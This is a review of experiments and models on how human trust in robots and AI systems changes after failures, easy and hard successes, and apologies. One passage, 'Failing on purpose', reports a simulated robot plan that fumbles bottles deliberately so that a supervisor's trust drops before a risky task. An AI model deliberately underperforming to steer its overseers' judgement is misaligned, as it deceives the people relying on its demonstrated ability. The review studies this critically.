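A more serious problem is that the gap can be lopsided even if no trust spreads from one task to another. Suppose someone starts by rating her trust in the robot at 5 for easy tasks and 3 for hard ones, and a successful demonstration raises only the watched task's rating, to 6. The gap between the two ratings is then 1 point if she watched a hard task and 3 points if she watched an easy one. The gaps differ only because she trusted the robot less with hard tasks to begin with.

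Some trust did spread, because ratings changed even for tasks in a different category from the ones people had watched. But Soh and colleagues report how those changes depended on category and outcome, not on difficulty. One of their models also produces the lopsidedness even though trust spreads equally well in both directions, because hard tasks start with lower trust that the evidence has to overcome. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people who have seen only easy successes stay wary of hard tasks, but weaker evidence that hard successes raise trust more.

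*Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2024) reports three experiments on whether a robot's performance in one setting changed what people expected of it in another. People's judgements of the robot varied so widely that no systematic transfer appeared.

*Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) used simulated drones for which a success in hard conditions was stronger evidence of capability than a success in easy ones. The 400 participants, recruited online, decided whether to let a drone choose where to photograph targets or to take control themselves. The more capable drone succeeded 100% of the time in clear weather, 83% in rain and 66% in thunderstorms, while the less capable one succeeded 66%, 0% and 0% of the time. A success in clear weather therefore multiplied the odds that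 a drone was the more capable one by only 1.5, while a single success in rain showed for certain that it was.

Participants' decisions to hand over control depended on both the drone's capability and what they thought it was trying to do, including how much risk it would accept. This complicates the argument for hard successes, because a drone that flies into a thunderstorm and returns with its photographs has shown that it will take such a risk as well as that it can handle it. A cautious supervisor might be more impressed by the drone but no more willing to hand over control.

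### The school maths test

The most direct test of whether people reason this way comes from economics. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) asked people to predict how ChatGPT would do on 414 multiple-choice questions from international school maths tests. They measured how hard each question was for humans by the percentage of people who got it wrong.

They expected people to use what they call an ability model, in which the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. A standard formula from the theory of examinations is one example:

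P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the solver's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates good solvers from bad ones, and c is the chance of guessing the right answer. If two solvers' abilities are 2 units apart, with a = 1 and c = 0, the likelihood ratio for a correct answer is close to 1 on a trivial question and rises towards 7.4 as the questions get harder.

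Dreyfuss and Raux say that the formula meets their requirement that harder successes be more diagnostic, but when solvers can guess, this holds only up to a point. If guesses are right a quarter of the time, the ratio peaks at about 1.9 and then falls back towards 1, because on a question that neither solver can do, both are guessing and a correct answer is no evidence of either's ability. Likewise, if the can behind the obstacle is so awkward that any robot needs luck to get it out, the supervisor should not be very impressed when one does.

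In the experiment, each participant saw one of the hardest questions and estimated the percentage chance that ChatGPT had answered it correctly. The participant then saw how ChatGPT had done on a different question, from either the easiest or the hardest tenth, and estimated the chance again. Accurate predictions earned a small bonus. A separate group made the same predictions about a randomly chosen person. The experimenters never mentioned difficulty.

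After a success, belief in ChatGPT rose by an extra 0.164 percentage points for each point of difficulty (standard error 0.028). The easy and hard questions in this part of the experiment were about 80 points apart, so a hard success raised belief by roughly 13 percentage points more than an easy one. The same calculation gives about 16 points for predictions about a person. Difficulty mattered less after failures. Failing an easy question lowered belief in ChatGPT by about 5 points more than failing a hard one.

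The results from 386 people who saw ChatGPT succeed are good evidence that people give hard successes extra weight, but it is less clear why. Participants always had to predict how ChatGPT would do on a hard question, so a hard success was also the more similar example. They may have reasoned that ChatGPT could answer this hard question because it had answered another, without concluding anything about its general ability. Dreyfuss and Raux raise this possibility, which would also help explain why difficulty mattered less after failures. An easy failure suggests lower ability than a hard one does, but it is less similar to the hard question.

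Under both explanations, a hard success should tell the supervisor more about the eleventh can, since that can is behind an obstacle too. If the next can is in the open, a supervisor who reasons by ability should still be reassured by a hard success, but one who reasons by similarity should learn more from an easy one.

Neither this experiment nor the one by Soh and colleagues tested trust repair, because no participant watched a system fail and then recover. The likelihood ratio of a success is the same before and after a failure as long as the possible explanations stay the same, so a Bayesian supervisor would still treat a hard success as stronger evidence than an easy one after a failure. Real supervisors may not, particularly if the failure makes them suspect a fault they had not considered.

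### Uneven ability

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a system good at hard tasks is at least as good at easy ones. That is generally safe to assume about people, but some AI systems fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard, a pattern Anthis and colleagues call a "jagged frontier".

The August 2023 version of ChatGPT that Dreyfuss and Raux used answered 82% of the maths test questions correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, and did about as well on the questions that people found hardest as on the easiest. Participants expected it to answer about 90% of the easiest questions correctly and 65% of the hardest. Their predictions explained 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's answers, compared with 39% for predictions about people. They gave extra weight to hard successes, which works for predicting people but did not work for ChatGPT.

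The rule can hold even for AI. Bard, a Google chatbot given the same test, got worse as questions became harder for people, by about 0.3 percentage points per point of difficulty. Participants expected almost exactly that slope from ChatGPT. How badly the inference misleads depends on the system, and few users will have the 414 test questions needed to measure it.

Experience only partly corrects the mistake. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had people assign each of 60 maths problems to an AI or a person, and showed them the result each time. The AI solved 66% of the problems in both the easy and the hard set, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem. When the experimenters presented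 it as a plain "black box", 15% did, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%.

In the accompanying theory, more evidence may not help a manager who firmly believes that a single ability governs success at every task. If the AI beats people at hard problems, she infers that it is more able than they are and will beat them at easy problems too. When it then does worse than she expected on easy problems, she lowers her estimate of its ability at both kinds, instead of concluding that it is good at hard problems and bad at easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a manager ends up using the AI for everything or for nothing, even when using it for only one type of problem would be most profitable.

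A hard success can therefore restore too much trust. A supervisor who sees the system do something impressive after a failure may stop checking its routine jobs, which could be where it failed.

People can also lose too much trust in a system after an error that a person would be unlikely to make. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real exchanges in which a parenting chatbot, though highly accurate overall, had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but some were further from what a sensible person would say, such as recommending baby food to someone who had asked about car seats. Trust fell 75% more after these stranger errors, and 39% of the participants who saw them later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable errors. Stranger errors do not always have a larger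 effect, since in the diagram study by Anthis and colleagues, errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

ChatGPT in 2023 is far behind current systems, so it matters whether the unevenness has lasted. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a computer, sorted its tasks by how long a person would need. Of the tasks needing more than two hours, 76% were hard for the five AI models it evaluated, meaning that the models' average score was below 0.3 out of 1. Of the tasks needing less than half an hour, 44% were still hard, and only 11% were easy, with an average score above 0.7.

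In these results, the models struggled with long tasks more often than short ones, so success at a long task is still a reasonable sign that one agent is better than another. But it is a bad reason to stop watching an agent on short tasks, because the models struggled with many of those too. The inference most likely to be wrong is from success on hard tasks to success on easy ones, which the participants in the study by Soh and colleagues seem to have found natural.

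The remedy is to judge difficulty by the machine's own record. Anthis and colleagues point out that calculators are also very unlike people, with superhuman arithmetic and no language, but people rely on them without hesitation because they know what to expect. A supervisor who has learned where a system tends to fail can give more weight to its successes there, however easy or hard the work would be for a person.

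## The case that any success restores trust

On the view that any success restores trust, people judge a system roughly by how often it has worked, give most weight to its latest attempts, and rely on it again once enough ordinary successes have followed a failure. A supervisor who doesn't know which jobs are hard for a robot can't weigh its successes by difficulty, but she can still count them, so ten cans retrieved from open shelves count as ten successes. Trust ratings give this view some support, since they can rise almost as much after an easy success as after a hard one.

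Laplace's rule of succession turns a tally into an expectation. After s successes and f failures, the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds is

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

Under the rule, someone who first sees a robot drop a can estimates its chance of success at 33%. One success raises the estimate to 50%, two raise it to 60%, and ten raise it to 85%. If the first attempt had also succeeded, the estimate after eleven successes would be 92%, so the failure still lowers the estimate, but only slightly. The rule has no term for difficulty, and none is needed if every attempt has the same chance of success.

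A full tally gives a failure last month the same weight as one this morning. Suppose instead that each success moves a supervisor's trust a quarter of the way towards 1, and each failure moves it a quarter of the way towards 0. If the robot drops a can, her trust falls from 0.90 to 0.68, and four successes, easy or hard, bring it back to 0.90. Giving older results less weight makes sense if the robot's condition can change, because its gripper may have worn out since an old success, or a technician may have fixed it since an old failure.

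In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues found that the latest outcomes affect trust more than earlier ones. They analysed ratings from 53 people who had watched videos of a robot arm collecting parts for a flat-pack table. Everyone saw the same two successes, two partial successes and two failures, but in different orders. Trust on a scale from 1 to 7 averaged 3.68 when the successes came last and 2.59 when the failures did. It averaged 3.65 when both failures came in the middle, followed by one partial and one full success. If people had weighed every outcome equally, these averages would have been about the same. Nobody rated their trust before the failures, though, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the lost trust came back.

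In Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal's *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), 54 people solved six puzzles with a robot that failed during the second, fourth and sixth. Their trust depended on the earlier failures as well as the latest one, even though the puzzles in between had no planned failures. Trust also fell less when the robot repeated the same failure than when it failed in a new way each time. People seem to notice what went wrong as well as how often, but a count of successes and failures leaves out what went wrong.

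### The bottle and the bin

The bottle experiment by Violette and colleagues is the best evidence that a few ordinary successes can restore trust. Its 326 participants chose whether to bet on the robot or on a coin before seeing the robot do anything, and again after each of three videos. The first video showed a failure, a failure followed immediately by a success, or a plain success. The other two always showed the robot putting the bottle in the bin without trouble.

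The table gives the average change in the score after the first video. The score runs from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot), and the standard errors are between 0.7 and 0.9.

| What went wrong | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper pushed the bottle instead of picking it up | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| The robot froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
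| It put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| It put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| It put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Nothing | | +1.31 |

The scores in the right-hand column don't differ significantly from one another, and Violette and colleagues conclude that a success straight after a failure has the same effect as a success with no failure before it. That conclusion is too strong, because each group had only about 30 people. The score rose by about 1.1 points less after a failure and a success than after a success alone, with a standard error of about 1, so a failure could well do lasting harm to trust that groups this small wouldn't reveal.

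After the two plain successes, 95% of all participants chose the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. That includes people who had never seen an uncorrected failure, but only 16 participants fell short of that level, so at least 129 of the 145 who had seen one (89%) reached it. One person in that group wrote that "the error from the first attempt has been resolved", and so seems to have decided that the fault was gone rather than counted successes.

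No money depended on this last choice, unlike the three before it. It was also a fairly undemanding test, since after one failure and two successes, Laplace's rule puts the robot's chance of succeeding next at 60%, which is enough to prefer it to a coin flip.

The final score still averaged 3.88 among people who had seen an uncorrected failure, compared with 4.58 among everyone else. But everyone else had seen three successes instead of two, so there would be a gap even if supervisors gave successes and failures equal weight. The final scores were higher than the scores from before the first video in every group, but those first scores were guesses about an unfamiliar robot. The experiment therefore shows that people can quickly come to expect success from a robot that made a bad first impression. A supervisor who has relied on a robot for months and then sees it fail may react differently.

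Violette and colleagues also gave the robot the same job at the same difficulty every time, so nobody had to decide whether a robot that could bin a bottle could also do something harder.

### Bottles before the wine glass

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a robot could use successes on low-risk tasks to win trust for a riskier one. A person and a robot cleared a table that held three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object instead.

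| Points for the team | Bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Letting the robot try a bottle can't lose points. Letting it try the can gains points on average only if its chance of success is above two in three, and for the glass, above three in four.

To learn how trust changes, the researchers had 222 people do the task online and rate their trust from 1 to 7 after each object. They then fitted a linear model:

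new trust = α × old trust + β + noise

The values of α and β depend on the object and on what happened to it. In general, trust rose when the robot succeeded, fell when it failed, and stayed level or dropped slightly when the person intervened. Successes raised trust most in people whose trust was low, which suggests that successes can help restore trust after a failure.

A further formula links trust to interventions:

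P(let the robot try) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)), where v = b × (points for success) + (1 − b) × (points for failure)

Here b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, which rises with trust. If b goes from 0.75 to 0.9, the chance that the person lets the robot take the glass goes from 50% to 86%. For a bottle, the chance goes only from 68% to 71%. As in the shelf task, trust hardly affects what people do unless the robot attempts something they worry about.

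This model of people's choices fitted only slightly better than one without trust. Its log-likelihood was about 3 higher, but it had at least three extra parameters, which roughly cancels the gain by Akaike's rule of thumb. The experiments that followed are better evidence.

In those experiments, the robot planned with a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when something important, here the person's trust, can't be observed directly. It estimated trust from whether people intervened, and chose the order of objects that should earn the most points overall, which was the bottles, then the can, then the glass. A comparison robot planned as if trust never changed, and started with the most valuable object, the glass, followed by the can and then the bottles.

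In the online experiment, 201 people watched videos, and those who saw the bottles go first intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. In the laboratory, with a real robot and 20 people, interventions fell by 100% on the can and 71% on the glass. Each laboratory group had only ten people, so a drop from seven interventions to two would produce the 71%.

The result for the can is more informative than the one for the glass. The bottles-first group intervened less when the robot reached for the can, even though they had seen it move only bottles and the other group had already had the chance to watch it move the glass. Some people in the other group had picked up the glass themselves, so they never saw whether the robot could move it. Starting with bottles has the practical advantage of avoiding this problem.

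Average reported trust did not differ significantly between the two orders. The bottles could still have worked by building trust, because the average covers the whole task, and what matters for the glass is how much people trusted the robot when it reached for it. Chen and colleagues also found that the same success raised trust more when it came early. People who let the robot take the glass at the start gained a lot of trust from it, which made up for the interventions of the others. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards first impressions. A simpler explanation is that people who had already watched several successes had less room to raise their trust ratings.

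Trust may not explain the whole drop in interventions. People may step in more at the start of any unfamiliar task, perhaps to see what happens, and that is when the glass-first robot attempted its riskiest object. A group that practised without seeing the robot succeed would have helped separate the two explanations.

The experiment also provides little evidence about trust repair, because the robot never failed. The penalty for failure also differed between objects. People may have thought the glass was harder to grip than a bottle, but a nine-point penalty would make them cautious even if they thought it was just as easy. The result is therefore evidence that low-stakes successes make people more willing to allow high-stakes attempts, which isn't quite the same as easy successes making them more willing to allow hard ones.

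### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues also worked out what the robot should do if it had a 90% chance of dropping the wine glass. Letting it try would then lose an average of 7.8 points, so the person and robot do best if the person takes the glass. The danger in this case is that the person trusts the robot too much. The researchers gave the robot the option of failing deliberately and cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3 points.

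The best plan starts with the can to test the person's trust. If she intervenes, her trust is already low and the robot has no reason to lower it. If she lets the robot continue, her trust is probably high, so the robot fumbles the bottles on purpose. This gives up at most 0.9 points, and by the time the robot reaches for the glass, she is likely to step in. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a plan designed to keep trust as high as possible.

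The robot failed on purpose only in simulation, where the fitted model stood in for people. That model treats trust as a single number, so failing with the bottle automatically lowers trust in the robot's handling of the glass. Real people may judge the two tasks more separately, since some participants in the experiment by Soh and colleagues explained their trust by how similar a task was to the ones they had watched. Another participant did reason as the plan requires, and doubted that the robot could follow a moving object because it had failed at the easier task of getting around a stationary one. This robot couldn't talk, but one that could would do better to tell the person that it is bad at handling glasses than to fail on purpose.

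### Grippers and prosthetic arms

Two studies of robotic limbs included a failure and a recovery. Chang, Torres and Stuart (2025), in *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, strapped a gripper to the forearms of nine people, who used it to move 81 foam blocks. The wearers gave it spoken commands, which were carried out by an operator standing at the controls, whom they believed to be only a researcher. The gripper worked perfectly for the first 27 blocks. During the next 27, it stopped closing too early 12 times, and the wearer had to finish the grasp by bending the wrist. It worked perfectly again for the last 27.

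Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100%, was 69% before people put the device on and 86% after they first used it. It fell significantly during the errors (p = 0.003), then returned to about its earlier level after only ordinary grasps. Each time, the experimenters asked people to consider all their experience since the start. By the end, the gripper had worked on 69 of 81 grasps, or 85%, compared with every grasp in the first phase, so trust based on the full record would have ended lower than it was before the errors. The recovery fits better with the idea that people gave most weight to recent outcomes, or decided that the fault was over.

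With nine people, "no significant difference" does not rule out a moderate loss of trust. One physical measure did stay higher than before the errors, namely how quickly people increased their force on the device just after the gripper stopped moving. They may have remained on guard or simply become faster, since they also finished the task sooner. The errors also did little harm. The researchers had shown everyone beforehand how to correct one, and people dropped hardly any more blocks when errors occurred.

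*Simulated robotic device malfunctions resembling malicious cyberattacks impact human perception of trust* (Abd, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar recovery from a worse fault. Ten people controlled a prosthetic hand and arm with their forearm muscles and tried to deliver a bottle ten times. On some deliveries, the experimenters swapped the control signals so that the arm didn't move when it should have. Their trust fell, then returned to its former level once the controls worked normally. Twenty people who worked with a robot assistant also regained trust after its malfunctions ended.

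In both studies, the system later succeeded at the same job it had failed, and the fault had ended completely. Ordinary successes were good evidence that the fault was gone, as with the loose wire in the earlier example.

### Recoveries without better performance

Trust can also return when the system has not improved. In *Do Mistakes Matter?*, Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024) had ten younger adults (average age 26) lie in a hospital bed while one robot wiped shaving cream off their leg and another fed them. Each robot made nine attempts. The first three had no errors, and the other six included three deliberate errors, with one or two in each set of three.

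Ratings of the bathing robot's reliability and competence fell after the first set with errors, then rose almost to their starting level after the next set. A higher success rate can't explain the recovery, because the next set had just as many errors on average. People may have got used to the errors or learned that they did no harm. Wald and colleagues suggest that people considered the bathing errors less serious than the feeding ones, though one bathing error left the robot's arm pressing on the participant's leg until the experimenters stopped it.

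The feeding robot had the same mixture of successes and errors, but its ratings fell and stayed down. Its errors included an empty spoon and food flung at the participant. If any success were enough to restore trust, the robot's roughly three successes per participant in those later sets should have helped too, unless the errors cancelled them out.

Nine older adults, with an average age of 82, also tried the feeding robot. Their ratings didn't change significantly at any point, so they don't show a quick recovery either. Only four said afterwards that they had noticed an error, and most of their comments about using the robot were about things its skill with a spoon wouldn't affect, such as human company.

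*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that is easy to misread in the same way. Each of 364 participants saw 14 images classified by an AI, with at most one of them misclassified. They played a military operator or a social media moderator, and rated their trust from 1 to 5 at the end.

| Average trust | No mistake | Mistake on the first image | Mistake on the last image |
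|---|---|---|---|
| Minor mistake | 3.26 | 3.24 | 3.30 |
| Severe mistake | 3.40 | 2.98 | 2.72 |

The minor mistake probably did not reduce trust, so there was no lost trust for later correct answers to restore. When the mistake came early and 13 correct answers followed, trust was almost the same as if there had been no mistake. Trust was no lower when the mistake came last, with no correct answers after it.

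The severe mistakes are more informative. Compared with no mistake, trust was 0.68 points lower when the severe mistake came last and 0.42 points lower when it came first. If the initial damage was the same in both cases, the 13 correct answers after the early mistake repaired less than half of it. One participant did regain trust fully, writing that the classifier "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Others thought a system capable of such a mistake would always need checking, however well it performed afterward.

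### Where the two views conflict

The bottle bets and the two studies of robotic limbs contradict the strict claim that only hard successes restore trust. People saw a robot fail at a simple job and then do it properly, and they came to trust it again. One could defend the strict claim by saying the job was hard for the robot, since it had failed at it, but then any job a system has failed at would count as hard, and the claim would rule out little.

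These results may be compatible with the shelf experiment, because most of the robot's failures there were at hard pick-ups. Judging by its success rates and how often students let it try, the robot dropped or knocked over about four objects behind obstacles for every one on an open shelf. An easy pick-up afterwards was therefore usually a success at a different task from the one the robot had failed. Easy successes might not restore trust after a failure at a hard task but still restore it after a failure at an easy one.

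The table-clearing experiment is the only one of these where people saw safe successes before a job that worried them more. It suggests that confidence can carry over, particularly between similar objects. One participant in the experiment by Soh and colleagues trusted the robot with a can because it was shaped like the bottle the robot had just moved. But the table-clearing experiment didn't include a failure, so it can't contradict a claim about restoring trust after one. The bathing robot's recovery and the classifier's minor mistakes don't contradict that claim either, because later successes didn't clearly restore lost trust in either case.

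None of these experiments compared easy and hard successes after a failure, so they don't test the weaker claim that hard successes restore more trust. For the supervisor who has seen ten easy pick-ups since the failure, trust depends largely on where the dropped can stood. If it fell from an open shelf, the robot has since done the same job ten times, and she will probably trust it there again. If it stood behind an obstacle, as the eleventh can does, she has not seen the robot succeed at the job it failed.

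## The case that failures outweigh later successes

Good evidence supports part of the third view, that a single failure moves trust ratings more than a single success does. The evidence that some of the lost trust never returns is much weaker, mainly because most experiments stopped soon after the failure.

### Gains and losses over forty trials

The most precise figures come from the experiment by Yang and colleagues. Participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each trial, they then chose from memory which of two pictures they had seen before, saw a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was right. The aid was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group. Participants knew that it made mistakes, but not how often.

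The table gives the average change in trust after a trial, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When the person's own answers were the same, a wrong recommendation lowered trust about three times as much as a right one raised it (3.7 against 1.2, and 4.2 against 1.6). Trust can still recover, because three or four right recommendations make up for a wrong one, and the supervisor in the introduction has seen ten good pick-ups.

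Trust fell more after a wrong recommendation when the person gave up a right answer to follow it (5.0 points) than when the person ignored it (3.7). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the aid was equally wrong in both cases. Alternatively, people who followed the aid may have trusted it more at that moment and so had more to lose. Either way, a supervisor who stops the robot just before it drops a can may lose less trust than one who watches the can fall. When the aid was right, the final outcome did not significantly affect trust.

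Trust rose by 1.9 points after a correct recommendation when the person had first chosen wrongly, and by 1.2 when they had already chosen correctly. This also supports the view that hard successes restore more trust, since a picture that someone misremembers is, roughly, one they find hard. The real difference may be larger, because people who guess between two pictures are right half the time, so some of the trials they got right were hard too. Participants rated their confidence before each recommendation, and researchers could use those ratings to separate guesses from memories.

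People may instead have trusted the aid more when it was useful. An aid that confirms a right answer doesn't change the outcome, however capable it is. The 1.2 points are also some evidence against the view that easy successes have no effect on trust, although Yang and colleagues averaged over all trials and did not look separately at those that followed a failure.

### The Beta-distribution model

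The steps in the table can't stay the same size for long. If each failure lowered trust by about 4 points and each success raised it by about 1.5, the group whose aid failed 12 times would have finished about 44 points below the group whose aid failed four times. The actual averages were 57 and 82, a gap of 25. The steps probably shrink as people gain experience, as they do in the model in Guo and Yang's *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020).

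The model treats trust as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two quantities. One, α, grows with good experiences, and the other, β, grows with bad ones:

- after a success, α increases by wˢ
- after a failure, β increases by wᶠ
- expected trust = α / (α + β)

A failure counts more than a success in the model when wᶠ is greater than wˢ. Guo and Yang fit these weights to each person's ratings. According to *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021), they tested the model on 39 people working with four simulated drones, and its typical error was 0.072.

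Suppose a supervisor starts with α = 8 and β = 2, so her trust is 0.80. The robot drops a can and then works perfectly.

| | Failure weighs the same as a success | Failure weighs three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After the failure | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| After 4 successes | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| After 10 successes | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| After 12 successes | 0.87 | 0.80 |

In general, the number of successes that undo one failure is

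(wᶠ / wˢ) × t / (1 − t)

where t is trust before the failure. With equal weights, it takes four successes to return to 0.80 but 19 to return to 0.95, so the robots that people trusted most take longest to recover. Long experience softens the blow without shortening the recovery. If the supervisor had started with α = 80 and β = 20, a triple-weighted failure would have lowered her trust only to 0.78, but she would still need 12 successes to get back to 0.80.

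The model therefore predicts that trust recovers slowly but fully after one failure. If the robot never fails again, trust eventually passes its old level, however heavily failures are weighted. The extra weight lowers trust permanently only if the robot keeps failing occasionally. Trust in a robot that succeeds 90% of the time would settle at 0.90 under equal weights and at 0.75 if failures weighed three times as much as successes.

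Difficulty has no effect in this model, because every success adds the same wˢ. Giving hard successes a larger weight would be easy, and the results of Yang and colleagues suggest that it would help. *TIP* (2023) instead extends the model to teams. A person's trust then also rises when a colleague trusts the robot more than she does, by an amount that depends on how much she trusts the colleague. She could therefore recover some trust without seeing the robot succeed.

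### Seven drives with one failure

Most of the evidence that trust does not fully recover comes from a master's thesis by Mishler (2019), *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*. In the experiment, 122 students each took seven drives in a simulated self-driving car and filled in a trust questionnaire after each one. In the fourth drive, roadworks blocked the lane. For one group the car steered around them, for another it sounded a tone to tell the driver to take over, and for a third it did nothing. Of the 42 students whose car did nothing, 26 crashed.

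Trust rose over the first three drives and then fell in the two groups whose car had not dealt with the roadworks. It rose again afterwards, mostly in the first drive after the failure, and levelled off below its earlier peak, at about its level after the practice session. Mishler plots the average scores without listing them, and a later conference summary, Mishler and Chen's *The Rise, Fall, and Repair of Trust for Automated Driving Systems* (2020), describes only the design, so it is hard to tell what share of the lost trust returned.

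This is weaker evidence of lasting damage than it looks, because Mishler told the students to rate the system over all the drives so far, and by the end it had failed in one drive out of seven. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which gives failures no extra weight, the estimated chance of a good drive is 80% after three good drives, 67% after the failure and 78% after three more good ones. A student who gave the failure no extra weight would therefore also have finished slightly below the peak, and well below the 89% that the rule gives a car with seven good drives. Trust also stopped rising in the group whose car never failed, so the failure may have had little to do with trust staying flat over the final drives.

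The recovery curve also combines the students whose car failed with those whose car asked them to take over, because the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. This is surprising because nearly all the drivers who got the request avoided the crash, and people in the picture experiment were more forgiving of harmless errors. Mishler suggests that drivers may have seen an unexplained request as a failure.

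Ebinger and colleagues found a more optimistic result in a driving study. The car swerved twice early in a 15-minute drive. Trust fell by an average of 31% after the first swerve but recovered fully by the end of the drive, about ten minutes after the second. Only 20 drivers experienced the early swerves, so the study could have missed a modest lasting loss. The wording of the question may explain some of the difference from Mishler's result. Ebinger and colleagues asked drivers how much they trusted the system "at the moment", so drivers could disregard a fault that seemed to be over.

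Mishler had also hoped to compare easy and hard drives by giving half the students daytime drives and half nighttime drives. The two groups' difficulty ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.25), probably because each student saw only day or only night. The students whose car failed did rate the fourth drive as harder, so they seem to have been judging the car rather than the road. The experiment therefore cannot show whether easy or hard successes repair more trust. Even if night driving had felt harder, students who saw the failure at night also saw all the later successes at night, so the design could not have separated the effect of a harder failure from the effect of harder successes.

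### When the robot keeps failing

In the puzzle experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, the robot failed in every second puzzle, but trust did not fall steadily. Trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 after a perfect first puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure, and the second and third failures produced no significant further drop. If failures always reduced trust more than successes restored it, trust should have kept falling as the robot alternated between the two.

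That result is a poor test of the third view, even though it appears to count against it, because a simple tally would be nearly flat after the first failure whether or not failures weigh more than successes. Under Laplace's rule, the estimate goes from 67% after the first puzzle to 50% after the first failure, and it is 50% again after each of the next two failures because a success comes in between. If failures weigh three times as much, the figures are 67%, 33%, 30% and 29%. Tabatabaei and colleagues collected ratings only after the first puzzle and the ones with failures. Ratings after the successful third and fifth puzzles would have shown whether trust recovered and fell again or stayed down.

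Their data are also less clear than their abstract about whether failing in a new way each time is worse. Trust did not differ significantly between repeated and varied failures (p = 0.36). People thought a robot with varied failures was less intelligent, but only after the second failure.

### Apologies, promises and denials

Good performance may restore trust slowly, and what a robot says after its mistakes may not fully restore it either. In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), a robot co-worker repeatedly made mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these fully restored people's belief in its trustworthiness, ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did restore the belief that the robot meant well, while denials worked worst overall.

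The university's news release, *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* (2023), says 240 people took part and the robot made three mistakes. Robert suggests in the release that there may be a limit to how often trust can fully recover. To show that three failures reach that limit, an experiment would have to follow them with a long run of good work and find that trust stayed down.

A related experiment by the same researchers, *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (2023), shows how little time such a design can leave for recovery. Its 400 participants checked ten boxes that a robot picked from a stack. In four groups, the robot picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth turns, then apologised, promised to get the next one right, claimed that something else must have gone wrong, or said nothing, depending on the group. In a fifth group, it made no mistakes. There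 were only two correct picks between errors, and by the formula above, anyone whose trust was higher than two-thirds would need more than two successes to recover from a failure, even if failures had no extra weight. *When Robots Say No* (2025) similarly objects that Esterwood and Robert's work on repeated mistakes may not have left time to repair trust before the next mistake.

In the box task, the robot also kept its promise for only two boxes. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. A promise may therefore be a bad idea unless someone has fixed the fault.

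*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) measured how much trust an apology restores. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks in one task and counted bricks in another. In each task, the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

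| Average trust (0–100) | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Share of the loss regained | 44% | 38% |

Whether this counts as incomplete recovery depends on the starting point. Trust averaged 65.3 before the students saw the robot do anything, so the apology after the failed delivery brought it back to where it began. Trust among Mishler's students also returned to roughly the level measured after practice, but not to its peak. Both results could mean that a failure erases the trust added by a few successes and leaves people's first impression of the machine intact.

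Everyone in the brick experiment got the apology, so some of the rise may have come from a pause or from answering the same questions again. The individual questions show more than the totals. After the failed delivery, ratings of the robot's friendliness returned to the high 70s following the apology, but ratings of its competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. Esterwood and Robert found much the same split between good intentions and ability. This seems sensible, since an apology gives a supervisor no reason to think the gripper works better than before.

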